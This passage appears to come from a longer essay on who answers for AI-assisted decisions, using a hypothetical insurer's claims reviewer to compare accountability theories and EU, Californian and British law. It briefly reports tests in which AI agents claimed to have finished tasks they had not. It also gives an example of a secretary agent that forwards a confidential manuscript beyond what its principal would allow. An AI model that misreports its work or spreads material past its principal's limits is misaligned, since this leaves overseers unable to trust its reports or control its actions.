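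A different moral argument does support requiring a human decision-maker. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka argues that when a decision profoundly affects someone's life, such as a life sentence or a refusal to cover life-saving treatment, that person deserves a decision-maker who appreciates what is at stake for them. She argues that a machine's decision would not show the person this respect, even if every human expert agreed that it was correct. She also thinks that people who hand such decisions to machines gradually lose the capacity to take responsibility for themselves and their society. She wants a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and wants the public to debate which ones.

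Her argument doesn't depend on errors or on who is penalised for them, so a more accurate model wouldn't answer it. The decision-maker bears the weight of the decision by taking it seriously, and could do so with no bonus or licence at risk. Somebody who worried about her own liability before denying a dying patient's claim might even have worried about the wrong thing. Critics can reply that a patient would rather have a correct decision from a machine than a respectful mistake from a person, and this is a serious objection where the machine is clearly more accurate. It has less force when the question is what the policy ought to cover, since there may be no agreed answer to measure accuracy against.

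A signature after 58 seconds would not satisfy Susienka. If ten of the insurer's 10,000 monthly claims concerned life-saving treatment, the reviewer could spend two hours on each of those and still have 140 hours left for the others. Her time for each ordinary claim would fall from about 58 seconds to about 50. The ordinary claims would lose little scrutiny, since she was barely reading them anyway.

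## Theories that tie responsibility to control

The insurer could give its reviewer two hours for each claim about life-saving treatment and still blame her for the ordinary claims she reads in 50 seconds. Several theories would rule this out because they tie what people answer for to what they can control. On these views, the human's role must be defined by both control and exposure to consequences. The theories differ on which kind of control matters, and one proposal tries to replace control with consent.

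### Matching accountability to control

Grote, Parker and Crowston (2026), in *Taming artificial intelligence*, argue that each party should have control and accountability in proportion, because control enables people to get good results from AI and accountability motivates them to. To have control in their sense, a person must be able to change a result, understand what the system is doing and predict what it will do next.

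The person accountable for a decision doesn't always control it. The insurer's reviewer is accountable for denials she has no time to judge, so she can't prevent errors even though she wants to. A claims director who sets the pace of review could prevent them, but has little reason to if nobody holds the director accountable for wrong denials. If the director passes the blame to the reviewer, she becomes a moral crumple zone.

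Grote and colleagues think AI makes such mismatches more likely for two reasons. Systems that learn can become too complex for even their developers to predict. Use also reshapes them, so developers and users each depend on things the other side does. A developer may have to answer for bias that came from data somebody else produced. The article assigns control and accountability according to how far a system acts and adapts by itself:

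| | Simple system | Complex system that has stopped learning | Complex system that keeps learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls outcomes | Users, if they understand the system and make the final decision | Users partly at best; developers partly, by limiting how people use it | Developers partly, by testing, monitoring and restricting it |
| Who is accountable for outcomes | Users | Developers | Developers |
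| Who is accountable for how the system works | Developers | Developers | Developers, or their senior managers if developers can't get enough control |

Each assignment of accountability holds only if the accountable party has the means of control. The insurer's model probably belongs in the middle column. The developer, not the reviewer, would then answer for wrong denials, and could reduce them by barring the model from reading handwritten forms. Developers can also choose a simpler system to keep control. Teams building conversational software for Amazon's Alexa mostly used scripted rules instead of large language models, and the rules kept the conversations within socially acceptable limits.

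Taken alone, the principle that accountability should match control is satisfied even when nobody controls a system and nobody is accountable for it. Grote and colleagues avoid this result by insisting that some human must be accountable, so accountability moves up to senior managers when developers lose control. Those managers probably understand the system less well than the developers do, but they control whether to release it and how much testing to pay for. The theory therefore has to count control over those earlier choices as enough for accountability.

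### Negotiating who answers for what

Left to themselves, developers and users would each try to keep control and avoid accountability. Grote and colleagues want them to negotiate both throughout the system's life, under rules they make together, rather than have one company dictate the terms. A party might then give up some control in exchange for a benefit. For example, the insurer's vendor could give up some secrecy by revealing how its model processes medical forms. The reviewer would then make fewer mistakes, and the vendor might face fewer lawsuits.

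In one of their examples, a company was building an AI hiring tool, and tensions arose when data scientists needed managers' and employees' performance assessments. The personnel department tried to persuade the staff that the tool would improve hiring, explained the legal and ethical limits to the data scientists, and introduced a common standard for assessments. In another example, researchers and a public health agency built a tool for tracing Covid-19 contacts. After long consultation, they chose a model everyone could understand over a slightly more accurate but far more complex one.

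The researchers and the agency both wanted the tracing to work, which must have helped. The insurer and its vendor both want to avoid lawsuits, and they could do so by making denials harder to challenge. Claimants would not take part in the discussions, and Grote and colleagues give only indirect consideration to the people AI decisions affect. They also acknowledge that powerful parties often get their way at others' expense. They hope that a shared norm of accountability will restrain such parties, but a company that profits from the mismatch can decline to adopt the norm. The article offers six propositions for later research to test but no data.

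### Judging people only on what they control

Management accounting has an older rule of this kind, the "controllability principle". Goizueta Business School's *Managers’ performance measures and their work behavior* explains the principle's claim that managers should answer only for results they directly control, because other measures reduce motivation and cause stress. Under this principle, the insurer could judge its reviewer on whether she opened the medical file, but not on the total number of wrong denials.

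The management scholar Robert Simons rejects the rule. *Designing High-Performance Jobs* (2005), a summary of his argument, describes a job as a balance of four "spans". The job supplies control, along with support from colleagues in other units, and requires its holder to be accountable and to influence others. Accountability can therefore exceed control in a well-designed job, as long as other people help make up the difference. Simons calls the excess the "entrepreneurial gap" and thinks it can push managers to seek influence beyond their own departments.

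Some companies deliberately create a gap between accountability and control. *How Top Managers Use the Entrepreneurial Gap to Drive Strategic Change* (Simons and Dávila, 2021) examines the German company Henkel from 2008 to 2013, when its senior managers used this gap to stimulate initiative. A study of one company can show what its managers intended, but not what would have happened without the gap.

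Two other studies suggest how a gap between accountability and control might help. In research that Goizueta describes, Karl Schuhmacher and others surveyed 432 managers. Those judged on measures they controlled less reported more stress, but they also interpreted their roles more flexibly and worked with peers on problems they couldn't solve alone. Zureich's *The (un)controllability principle* found in an experiment that holding people accountable for things outside their control, such as a colleague's performance, could improve their decisions. Zureich's explanation is that people focused on a goal ignore information that seems irrelevant to it, and accountability makes more information seem relevant.

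### When a reviewer could seek influence

Suppose misread handwriting causes 30 of the model's 100 monthly errors, and the insurer bases part of the reviewer's bonus on the total. Under the controllability principle, she would have no reason to investigate the cause. Under Simons's approach, she might spend eight hours a month tracing wrong denials and persuading the engineers to fix the fault, which would reduce her time for each claim only from about 58 seconds to about 55. If the engineers fixed it, the insurer would make 30 fewer errors every month from then on, probably a larger reduction than she could achieve by reading faster.

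She could respond this way only if she found out which denials were wrong, could leave her queue for a few hours, and could reach engineers who had some reason to listen. Managers can often do these things, but reviewers often can't. The bank employees who had to explain automated loan refusals were accountable to customers for much more than they controlled, but that accountability had not given them a way to record exceptions. By Simons's own test, their jobs were out of balance because they had too little control and support to meet the demand.

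Research that Grote and colleagues cite supports the same conclusion. Accountability caused less stress among people with more autonomy at work, and it reduced biases in judgement only when people understood those biases. Wider accountability may make a reviewer who has never heard of automation bias worry more without checking any better.

Simons's argument also concerns targets, which are different from blame. An insurer might reasonably reduce a reviewer's bonus because the whole department made too many errors, if she knew the terms and could influence the total. It doesn't follow that she deserves blame for a particular denial she could not have caught.

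### Grading human involvement

Neither the controllability principle nor Simons's reply provides a way to measure how much control someone has. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) borrow one from computability theory, the mathematical study of which problems a machine can solve. An "oracle machine" is an imaginary computer that can ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. One problem "reduces" to another if a machine that could look up answers to the second could solve the first. The paper treats the human as the oracle and classifies systems by how the machine uses the human's answers.

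A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers leave different sets of results possible. The option to stop the machine doesn't count. This gives three grades:

| Grade | Kind of computation | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | A total function: the input alone fixes the output, though the human can stop the process | The reviewer can block a denial but can't replace it with a payment |
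| Endpoint action | A many-one reduction: the machine asks one real query and gives the answer as its output | The model sets out the evidence and the reviewer chooses to pay or deny |
| Involved interaction | A Turing reduction: the machine asks more than one real query, possibly with no fixed limit | The model asks whether a note reads "wrist" or "waist", and her answer determines what it asks next |

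The classification helps expose token reviewers. If the insurer's reviewer can change any recommendation, her role looks like endpoint action. But if she approves every recommendation, the model alone determines the result, just as it would if she had no power to change it.

The grades are less informative about what a person can manage in practice. Chiodo and colleagues point out that answering 20 yes-or-no questions is mathematically much like making one choice at the end from a list of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, options. A person can answer 20 questions but can't read a list that long. The number of real queries also doesn't show whether the person has the time or knowledge to answer them.

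The 2019 fire at Notre-Dame Cathedral in Paris shows how badly endpoint action can fail. The detection system reported a fire without giving its exact location, and staff had to confirm it before anyone called the fire brigade. The employee on duty was unsupervised and on his third day. He sent a guard, who climbed to the attic of the wrong building. More than 30 minutes passed between the first alarm and the call to the fire brigade. The process relied on staff to confirm the fire but didn't give them what they needed to do so. Chiodo and colleagues therefore combine the three grades with five sources of failure: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the human and outside pressures.

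### Responsibility and explainability

Chiodo and colleagues find that responsibility does not simply rise with the grade of control, from people who can only stop the machine to people who shape its work throughout. Involved interaction gives people more influence, but it also makes their responsibility harder to establish. Each answer the person gives changes what the machine does next, and each new question from the machine changes how the person sees the case. After a bad outcome, it may be impossible to tell which step caused it. With endpoint action, the person's contribution is easy to find because it is a single decision at the end.

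Explainability, by contrast, improves as the machine asks more questions. Each question reveals something about what the machine is doing, so one large black box becomes several smaller ones. Chiodo and colleagues conclude that there is an unavoidable trade-off between making a process easy to explain and making responsibility for it easy to assign.

Calling the trade-off "unavoidable" seems too strong; it is better understood as a tendency. Suppose the reviewer reads the note as "waist" and the model denies the claim. If the insurer has kept a full record, it can run the case again with "wrist". If the model then approves the claim, the reviewer's answer made the difference. This test fails if the new answer leads to a question nobody asked her, since the insurer can't know how she would have replied. Reruns would therefore settle only some cases.

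Responsibility that is easy to assign may still be unfair. A reviewer's signature on a denial makes her contribution obvious, even if she had less than a minute to decide. Chiodo and colleagues oppose placing sole liability on the human at any grade, except perhaps for deliberate malice or serious negligence.

They suggest sharing liability according to how much each party increased the risk. The model is a series of British cases about workers who developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could establish which employer's fibres had caused the disease, so courts sometimes divided liability by length of exposure. An employer responsible for 30% of the exposure paid 30% of the damages. (Parliament later let victims recover the full amount from one employer, which could then pursue the others.)

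This would spread the cost of a wrong denial among the insurer that set the pace of review, the developer that used poor training data and perhaps the reviewer. Asbestos liability can be divided by years of exposure, but there is no obvious common unit for comparing a short deadline with bad data. Courts would have to estimate each share, which might favor the company with the best records and lawyers.

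### Setting an agent's limits in advance

Questions are of little use when an agent acts dozens of times an hour. For such systems, Baum and colleagues move the human's control to before the agent acts. In their example, a research leader's secretary agent has a good reason, such as a full calendar, each time it declines a meeting. Over a week, though, most of the refusals go to students seeking supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The agent also forwards an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people, each with some reason to see it, and the confidential work spreads much further than the leader would have allowed.

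Under anticipatory oversight, she first writes what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda. It sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, what it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand a decision back to her. She later reads the agent's record for patterns and revises the agenda. Her first version may not mention students, because she takes her duty to them for granted. After the week of refusals, she sees that she needs to include it.

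This method requires software that can represent reasons with exceptions, keep a record in which the leader can see patterns, and promptly adopt her revisions. Baum and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished, and a leader would learn little from such reports. If the software can't meet these conditions, they say, people should postpone using it where the risks are high.

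### Answering without being at fault

Baum and colleagues argue that a person who sets an agent's limits must answer for harm within her role even if she did nothing wrong. They call this strict moral answerability. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A role brings duties to guard against certain harms. A driver must guard against collisions, and a research leader against leaks of confidential work.
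2. The agenda she writes puts those duties into words.
3. When an agent acts for her, she guards against harm by setting its limits, checking what it did and revising them.
4. What people must answer for afterwards depends on what they had to guard against beforehand, a principle that comes from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff.
5. So if the agent causes a harm of that kind, she must answer for it, even if her agenda was sound and she could not have foreseen the particular case.

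"Strict" comes from criminal law, where some offences require no intention, recklessness or negligence. Here, she owes an account of her conduct. She may show that the agent did nothing wrong, or admit that the agenda had a gap but explain why she couldn't reasonably have noticed it. She may also reply that the harm fell outside her role, or that the agent didn't cause it. If none of these applies, she can acknowledge the harm and apologise. Blame is appropriate only if she has neither a justification nor an excuse. The neglected student can demand an answer even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent refused the meeting.

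On the philosopher David Shoemaker's account of answerability, the last step would fail. He holds that people are answerable for a harm only if it reflects their judgement, so that they could look back and find something to change in how they decide. They must also have had the opportunity at the time to respond to the reasons against what they did. If a draft leaks in a way nobody could have foreseen, the research leader had no such opportunity and has nothing to change in how she decides, so on his view she is not answerable for the leak.

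Maximilian Kiener, one of Baum's co-authors, replies that there are two kinds of opportunity. She had no chance to stop this leak as it happened, but she had an earlier chance to take precautions against leaks. Taking precautions is a way of responding to the reasons against leaking drafts. Shoemaker's objection shows only that she lacked the first kind.

Shoemaker could reply that this makes her answerable for her precautions, not for the leak. If the precautions were flawless, she can say so, and it isn't clear what remains to explain. Kiener's position is still plausible because it requires so little of her. Punishing someone for an unforeseeable leak would be harsh, but it isn't harsh to ask her to explain to the colleague whose draft leaked how she had tried to prevent it. The colleague can't know that the precautions were flawless until she has explained them.

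Under this theory, the claims director at the insurer is answerable. She decides which claims the model handles and when it must refer one to a person, so she had an earlier chance to take precautions, and the reviewer had no comparable chance. If the model exceeds limits that the director set properly, its developer must answer. The director and the developer may both have to answer in full for the same denial, since Baum and colleagues don't treat answerability as a fixed quantity to be divided among people.

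The director may have had limited freedom too. If the board gave her a budget that allows only a minute per claim, her agenda partly reflects the board's decision. Baum and colleagues recognise that employers and regulators constrain what people can write into an agenda, but they leave for later work the case where the principal is an institution, as it would be for most insurers. Strict answerability also doesn't determine who pays the claimant, so it would have to operate alongside liability.

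### Luck and the appearance of control

Suppose two research leaders write identical agendas for their AI agents with equal care. One leader's agent receives only routine requests, while the other's receives a strange one and leaks a draft. People seem to judge the second leader more harshly for something she didn't control, a problem philosophers call moral luck.

Baum and colleagues accept that their theory shifts this luck without removing it, from whether the agent happened to behave well in one case to whether the agenda happened to cover the cases that arose. They argue that each leader is answerable for what her agent does within her role, however the cases turn out, and that luck affects only whether her answer ends in a justification, an excuse or blame. The second leader can excuse herself by showing that nobody could have expected the request. But in practice only she has a colleague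 demanding an explanation, so luck still determines who has to give one. That would matter a good deal if the process were public or threatened her career.

Agendas and inspection records can also create an illusion of control. The insurer could write an agenda that requires its agent to treat claimants fairly, then file monthly reports without changing anything. Baum and colleagues call this oversight theatre and concede that their framework can't prevent it. They think the framework makes the pretence easier to spot, because a real agenda includes reasons and a real inspection involves looking for patterns across many actions. The director would still be answerable if the oversight were only for show. But somebody outside the department would have to read the reports and notice that the agenda never changed.

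### Accepting responsibility in advance

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2015) propose a way to assign responsibility without control. A person of sufficiently high standing could agree beforehand to take responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does, even if that agreement is the person's only connection to the weapon's actions. They call this "blank check" responsibility. In return, the person would enjoy the prestige of a high office. They offer the proposal as an answer to Sparrow, who thought that nobody could fairly bear responsibility for such a weapon's choices.

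One advantage of this arrangement is that everyone knows in advance who will answer for any harm, so nobody has to look for someone to blame afterward, when the nearest employee is the easiest choice. A general who must sign before the weapon goes into use also has a strong reason to ask how well it works.

Consent can create some kinds of responsibility more easily than others. A person who guarantees a friend's loan owes the money if the friend defaults. Someone could similarly agree to pay for a machine's errors or to face the victims' questions. But agreement can't make it true that she did wrong, so it can't make her blameworthy for the machine's choice. She might deserve blame for signing recklessly, but that is a different fault. If a victim's family wanted the guilty party to suffer, punishing her would only make someone suffer who had agreed to take responsibility.

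The proposal looks much worse when the person is junior. Suppose the insurer offers the reviewer an extra $200 a month to accept contractual responsibility for the model's wrong denials. On the figures used for the insurer's bond, she would owe $25,000 a month, or $12,500 if she caught half of the wrong denials. Nobody who understood those figures and had another choice would sign. Her signing would suggest that she didn't know the error rate or couldn't afford to refuse the job.

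She would need to know the error rate, be able to refuse without losing her job, and receive enough in return. If she caught no errors, fair pay for the risk would be at least $25,000 a month. At that price she would in effect be selling insurance to the insurer, which a company with capital could do better. A milder clause, under which she agreed only to explain denials to claimants, would burden her less but achieve little unless she also got the time and information to explain them.

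The claims director is a more suitable volunteer. She knows the error rate, her salary and position give her something in return, and she can refuse to sign until the insurer allows more time for each claim. But these facts also suggest that she has control. Her consent makes clear who will answer for decisions she could already influence. The reviewer's consent would have to substitute for influence she doesn't have, and it would not change the model, the time limit or the number of wrong denials.

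## How laws divide control and liability

A contract can make a reviewer pay for a model's errors, but it can't give her more time or a better view of the model. Legislators can change both who controls a system and who pays for its errors, though most laws deal mainly with one or the other. Some require an organisation to have a capable person oversee the system, but don't settle who pays when that person misses something. Others settle who pays and let organisations work out how to avoid liability. Two British regimes try to address both control and liability.

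### What the AI Act requires of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act adopts the control definition. Its oversight rules cover only "high-risk" systems, a category made up of certain regulated products and a list of uses in areas such as credit, employment and policing. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended to July 2026, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to the job must be able to:

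- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- override the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely.

The second ability is a weak requirement, because a reviewer can know that she tends to follow the model and still follow it. Article 14 sets a minimum amount of checking only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. In that case, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

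The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if there is reason to think the system may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk even when used as instructed. If the system helps to make decisions about people in one of the listed areas, the deployer must tell them so. The article does not explicitly require the deployer to give overseers enough time. "Support" might include time, and an organisation that allowed a minute per case would struggle to show that it had provided support, but a regulator would have to make that argument.

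Neither article imposes a duty on the overseer personally. If oversight fails because she wasn't trained, the deployer, not the overseer, has broken the law. The articles also provide no compensation for anyone harmed by the decision.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A system already on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. For example, a bank that launched a credit-scoring model in November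 2027 and never changed its design significantly would not have to provide human oversight of it under the Act.

### Why the Act may not reach the insurer

The hypothetical insurer might never owe its claimants one either. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, interpret the entry on health and life insurance as covering systems that assess a person's risk or set a premium, but not those that check whether a claim is valid or calculate payouts. The draft concedes that the results of these excluded systems may affect what people get from their insurance. The law firm William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* reads the draft the same way.

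So a European insurer would need a trained overseer for the model used to price a patient's policy, but not for the model used to refuse payment for her operation. Insurance models are regulated because they can have serious consequences for people's lives and health. This distinction is hard to reconcile with that reason, since a refusal to pay can have the same consequences. The Commission could still change this example before the draft is final, though the Act's wording ("risk assessment and pricing") gives it limited room.

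The insurer would still have some duties. EIOPA (2025), the EU's insurance supervisor, issued an opinion on how existing insurance law applies to AI, covering record-keeping, explainability and human oversight. The AI Act also requires organisations to take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, even when the systems they use aren't high-risk. Before the Omnibus weakened this rule, they had to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge.

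The draft is firmer about token reviewers. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, so a developer cannot avoid that classification by requiring a human to sign off. This removes one incentive to advertise a human in the loop. The human's role matters only as evidence that the system performs a minor task, such as preparing a file for a person to assess.

### When human involvement counts

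EU privacy law, by contrast, treats decisions differently depending on whether a person took part. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. In both cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the result.

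Medical claims face a further restriction because a fully automated decision may use health data only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest, and in either case with suitable safeguards. An insurer that let its model decide claims alone would have to meet these conditions, but one with a human reviewer can argue that its decisions aren't solely automated and that Article 22 doesn't apply. The reviewer may therefore be legally useful to the insurer even if she never corrects a decision.

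The question of how much human involvement is enough came up indirectly in the SCHUFA case, which the EU's highest court decided in December 2023 (CJEU, 2023). SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the company what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

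The German court that referred the case saw that if the bank alone counted as making a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision where the bank "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases, so the ruling depends on how the bank used the score.

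Applying this to the insurer takes some inference, because its model and its reviewer belong to the same organisation rather than to two separate companies. But the reasoning suggests that a person's presence at the last step doesn't settle the matter if an earlier, automated step determines the result. European data protection authorities had already taken a similar view in guidelines that require the involvement of someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

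How often the reviewer agrees with the model is a poor test of this. If the model is wrong on 1% of claims, she would agree with it on 99% if she caught every error and on 100% if she never looked at a file. A court would do better to ask how long she spends on each claim, what she can see and whether she catches planted errors.

Article 22 may change. A separate part of the EU's simplification package would amend it, but *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi, reports that a compromise text in the Council appeared to drop the change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the privacy amendments were still under negotiation in the summer of 2026.

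### Denials that only a clinician may make

California has a narrower rule that fits the insurance example better. SB 1120, a 2024 statute in force since January 2025, bars a health insurer's software from denying, delaying or modifying care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may do so, and they must first consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

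This is a control rule that also specifies what the person has to look at. A doctor who signed in 1.2 seconds could hardly claim to have considered a patient's history. The rule covers only decisions that go against the patient, so the software may approve care on its own. Suppose 1,000 of the insurer's 10,000 monthly recommendations are denials on medical grounds. If a clinician reviewed only those, she would have almost ten minutes for each instead of under a minute. Nobody would catch claims the model wrongly approved, but those errors cost the insurer money and don't leave a patient without treatment.

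The statute sets no minimum time. It also doesn't cover denials on other grounds, such as a policy exclusion, so an insurer might be tempted to relabel some of its denials.

### Laws that settle who pays

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive comes close to a pure exposure rule. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The maker of a defective product must pay for the harm it causes whether or not the maker was careless, so liability doesn't depend on what a supervisor did or failed to do. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date.

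Control does matter for defects that arise after a product leaves its maker's hands. The maker can normally escape liability for these defects, but not if they lie in software updates it controls or in its failure to supply updates needed for safety. Lawmakers evidently thought that a company that can still change a product should be liable for it.

The directive would do little for most of the insurer's claimants. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not a purely financial loss such as an unpaid bill. A patient whose condition worsened while she waited for surgery might count as injured. She would then have to show that the software for sorting claims was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and it isn't clear that courts will judge such software by its safety. Her ordinary remedy is to sue the insurer under the policy.

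A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have helped claimants who had to prove fault. In some cases it would have required courts to presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. But its preamble excluded harm from a human assessment that merely took the system's advice into account, on the grounds that such harm can be traced to a person. That might have excluded the insurer's model, which only recommends, so the presence of even a nominal reviewer could have deprived the claimant of the law's help.

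California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute creates no new right to sue, so the claimant still needs a ground such as negligence or breach of contract. It also leaves other defences available, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people, so the insurer's developer can still argue that the reviewer caused the harm.

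### Laws that join control to cost

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves liability along with control of the car. The government may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel without anyone controlling it or watching the road in order to step in immediately. A company must answer to regulators for how each authorised car drives. The person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge, can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. She is still responsible for things she controls, such as insurance, and must take over if the car gives her proper warning. Under an earlier statute, the car's insurer compensates victims and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

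The condition for authorisation matters as much as the immunity, because it stops a company from having its car approved as self-driving while relying on a bored human to catch its mistakes, as happened in the Tempe crash. Anyone who must supervise the car remains as exposed to liability as before, because the immunity covers only people whose supervision the car doesn't need. The Act therefore wouldn't have protected Rafaela Vasquez, whose test vehicle needed constant watching. In law, she would still have been driving it. The same is true of someone using a driver-assistance system such as Tesla's Autopilot.

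Most of the Act still depends on detailed regulations. The government's published timetable has the full scheme starting in the second half of 2027.

The Senior Managers regime, which has covered British banks since 2016 and insurers since 2018, applies the same idea to senior posts. Each senior manager has a written statement of their areas of responsibility. If the firm breaks a regulatory rule in one of those areas, the regulator can fine or ban the manager only if it shows that the manager didn't take the steps a person in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach.

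The best-known case concerned a 2018 computer migration at the bank TSB that locked many customers out of their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure that the bank managed its main supplier properly. He was fined even though he hadn't written the faulty software or started the migration himself, because his job was to find out whether the supplier was ready. The insurer's claims director has a similar job when she buys a model.

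The "reasonable steps" test addresses the weakness of relying on exposure alone, because a manager who did what she could has a defence even if the outcome was terrible. It also encourages paperwork, because a director who expects an investigation has good reason to collect reports showing that she asked the right questions, whether or not she acted on the answers.

### One wrong denial under three regimes

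Suppose the model wrongly recommends refusing an operation, the reviewer signs the refusal, and the patient gets worse while she waits. The insurer could be in California or Britain, depending on the rule under discussion.

| | Who must act before the error | Who pays after it |
|---|---|---|
| California's clinician rule (control) | A clinician, who must consider the patient's history before any denial on medical grounds | The rule doesn't compensate the patient; the state can penalise the insurer |
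| AB 316 (cost) | Nobody in particular | Whoever the patient can prove liable, insurer or developer, without the excuse that the AI acted alone |
| Senior Managers regime (both) | The manager responsible for claims, who must take reasonable steps to stop the firm breaking the rules | The insurer, under the policy and through any fine; the manager too, if the regulator proves she fell short |

Of the three, only the clinician rule would have put this patient's file in front of someone with medical knowledge, but it would not compensate her for her losses. AB 316 might help her in court, perhaps years later, but it would encourage the insurer to take care beforehand only as far as it expected patients to sue. The British regime applies to the person who decided that a minute per claim was enough, but it doesn't require that person to allow more time, and any fine would go to the state rather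 than the patient.

A claimant in California could rely on both the clinician rule and AB 316, much as Shavell recommended combining regulation with liability. But unlike the British regime, the two laws together don't ensure that a named manager faces personal consequences if the reviews are a sham.

### Does the law set reviewers an impossible task?

Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, published in the digest of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, argues that laws such as the AI Act require a person to be present without ensuring that the person can oversee anything. People can't reliably watch a system that is nearly always right, so requiring them to is "effectively mandating a breach of duty", and the operator then takes the blame for faults in the design. Htin gives the example of social workers who use software to predict risks to children.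 People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a child dies, but also blame them if they follow it and it discriminates.

The best reply is that the reviewer herself can't break Article 14 or Article 26 of the Act, because their duties fall on the developer and the deployer. Under Article 14, the developer must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to someone with the competence and support to do the job. If no person could oversee a particular system, the lawful course is to keep it off the market, which seems a sensible result rather than a trap.

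This reply doesn't fully answer the criticism. Her employer can still discipline her, and a court hearing a negligence claim may assume that she should have overseen the system because the law calls her an overseer. A regulator may also accept a training certificate as proof of competence, in which case the organisation will have complied without making the reviewer any better at her task.

Htin examines negligence through the Learned Hand formula, under which a party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Htin thinks AI makes the formula hard to apply. If a hospital uses a system because it detects tumours that no doctor can see, a doctor can't verify its findings by eye, so the burden of requiring that check approaches infinity. Courts that can't estimate B tend to infer from the accident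 that somebody must have been careless.

In the insurer's case B is easier to estimate, and the answer depends on whether the precaution is the insurer's or the reviewer's. Suppose 50 of the 100 monthly errors are wrong denials of $5,000 each, as in the bond example. The expected harm is then $25 per claim. A careful ten-minute reading by someone paid $60 an hour costs $10. If it catches half of the wrong denials, it prevents $12.50 of harm, so by this formula the insurer is negligent if it doesn't pay for careful reading. (In practice the claimant would sue on the policy, and careful readers would also make some mistakes.) But the reviewer has only 160 hours a month, and spending ten minutes on every claim would take her nearly 1,700, so no court should find her careless for not doing it.

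Htin would keep negligence as the basis of liability but replace the vague duty to oversee with three more definite ones:

1. Deployers would have to design the reviewer's work around human limits. The system might show when it is uncertain and which facts it relied on, or make her record her own view before she sees its recommendation. She would also train on examples of its failures.
2. Courts would presume a developer negligent when its system caused harm that nobody could explain, unless it had followed a recognised standard of risk management. Texas already protects developers who follow one.
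3. Both would have to monitor the system after release and report serious failures to a central database. Once a type of failure appeared there often enough, nobody could call it unforeseeable.

The first duty would help the insurer's reviewer the most. She can't form her own view of a claim in under a minute, so the insurer would have to give her fewer claims. Under the second, a developer with complete paperwork could rebut the presumption even though its model misreads handwriting, and claimants would again have to prove how an opaque system failed. Htin treats compliance as initial rather than conclusive evidence of care, which leaves claimants some chance.

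Htin cites a similar presumption in the new Product Liability Directive. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective or that it caused the harm, the court must presume what the claimant can't prove, as long as she shows that it is likely. The maker may rebut the presumption.

### The reviewer as a shield

Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, is less concerned that humans in the loop fail than that others benefit from their failures. Companies sometimes put a person in the loop for legal protection, which makes that person a moral crumple zone by design, there to take the blame when the system fails. In Tschider's view, companies have made humans "the safety in otherwise unsafe systems" when they should have improved safety.

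Human supervision can shield a company from liability in more than one way. If the injured person was supposed to supervise the system, as a driver or a patient with an automated insulin pump might be, the company can argue that she contributed to her own injury. If the argument succeeds, it reduces her damages in most American states and can eliminate them in a few. Contracts can strengthen the argument by making customers responsible for supervising a product they don't understand. If the supervisor is somebody else, such as an insurer's reviewer, the developer can argue that the supervisor's decision was the real cause of the injury.

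American law adds other obstacles. Someone suing for negligence has to show that the harm was foreseeable and what caused it, and may be unable to show either if even the developer can't explain the output. Product liability would suit the claimant better, but it traditionally covers physical goods, and courts disagree about whether software counts. The same faulty model might therefore fall under different rules in a robot than on an insurer's server.

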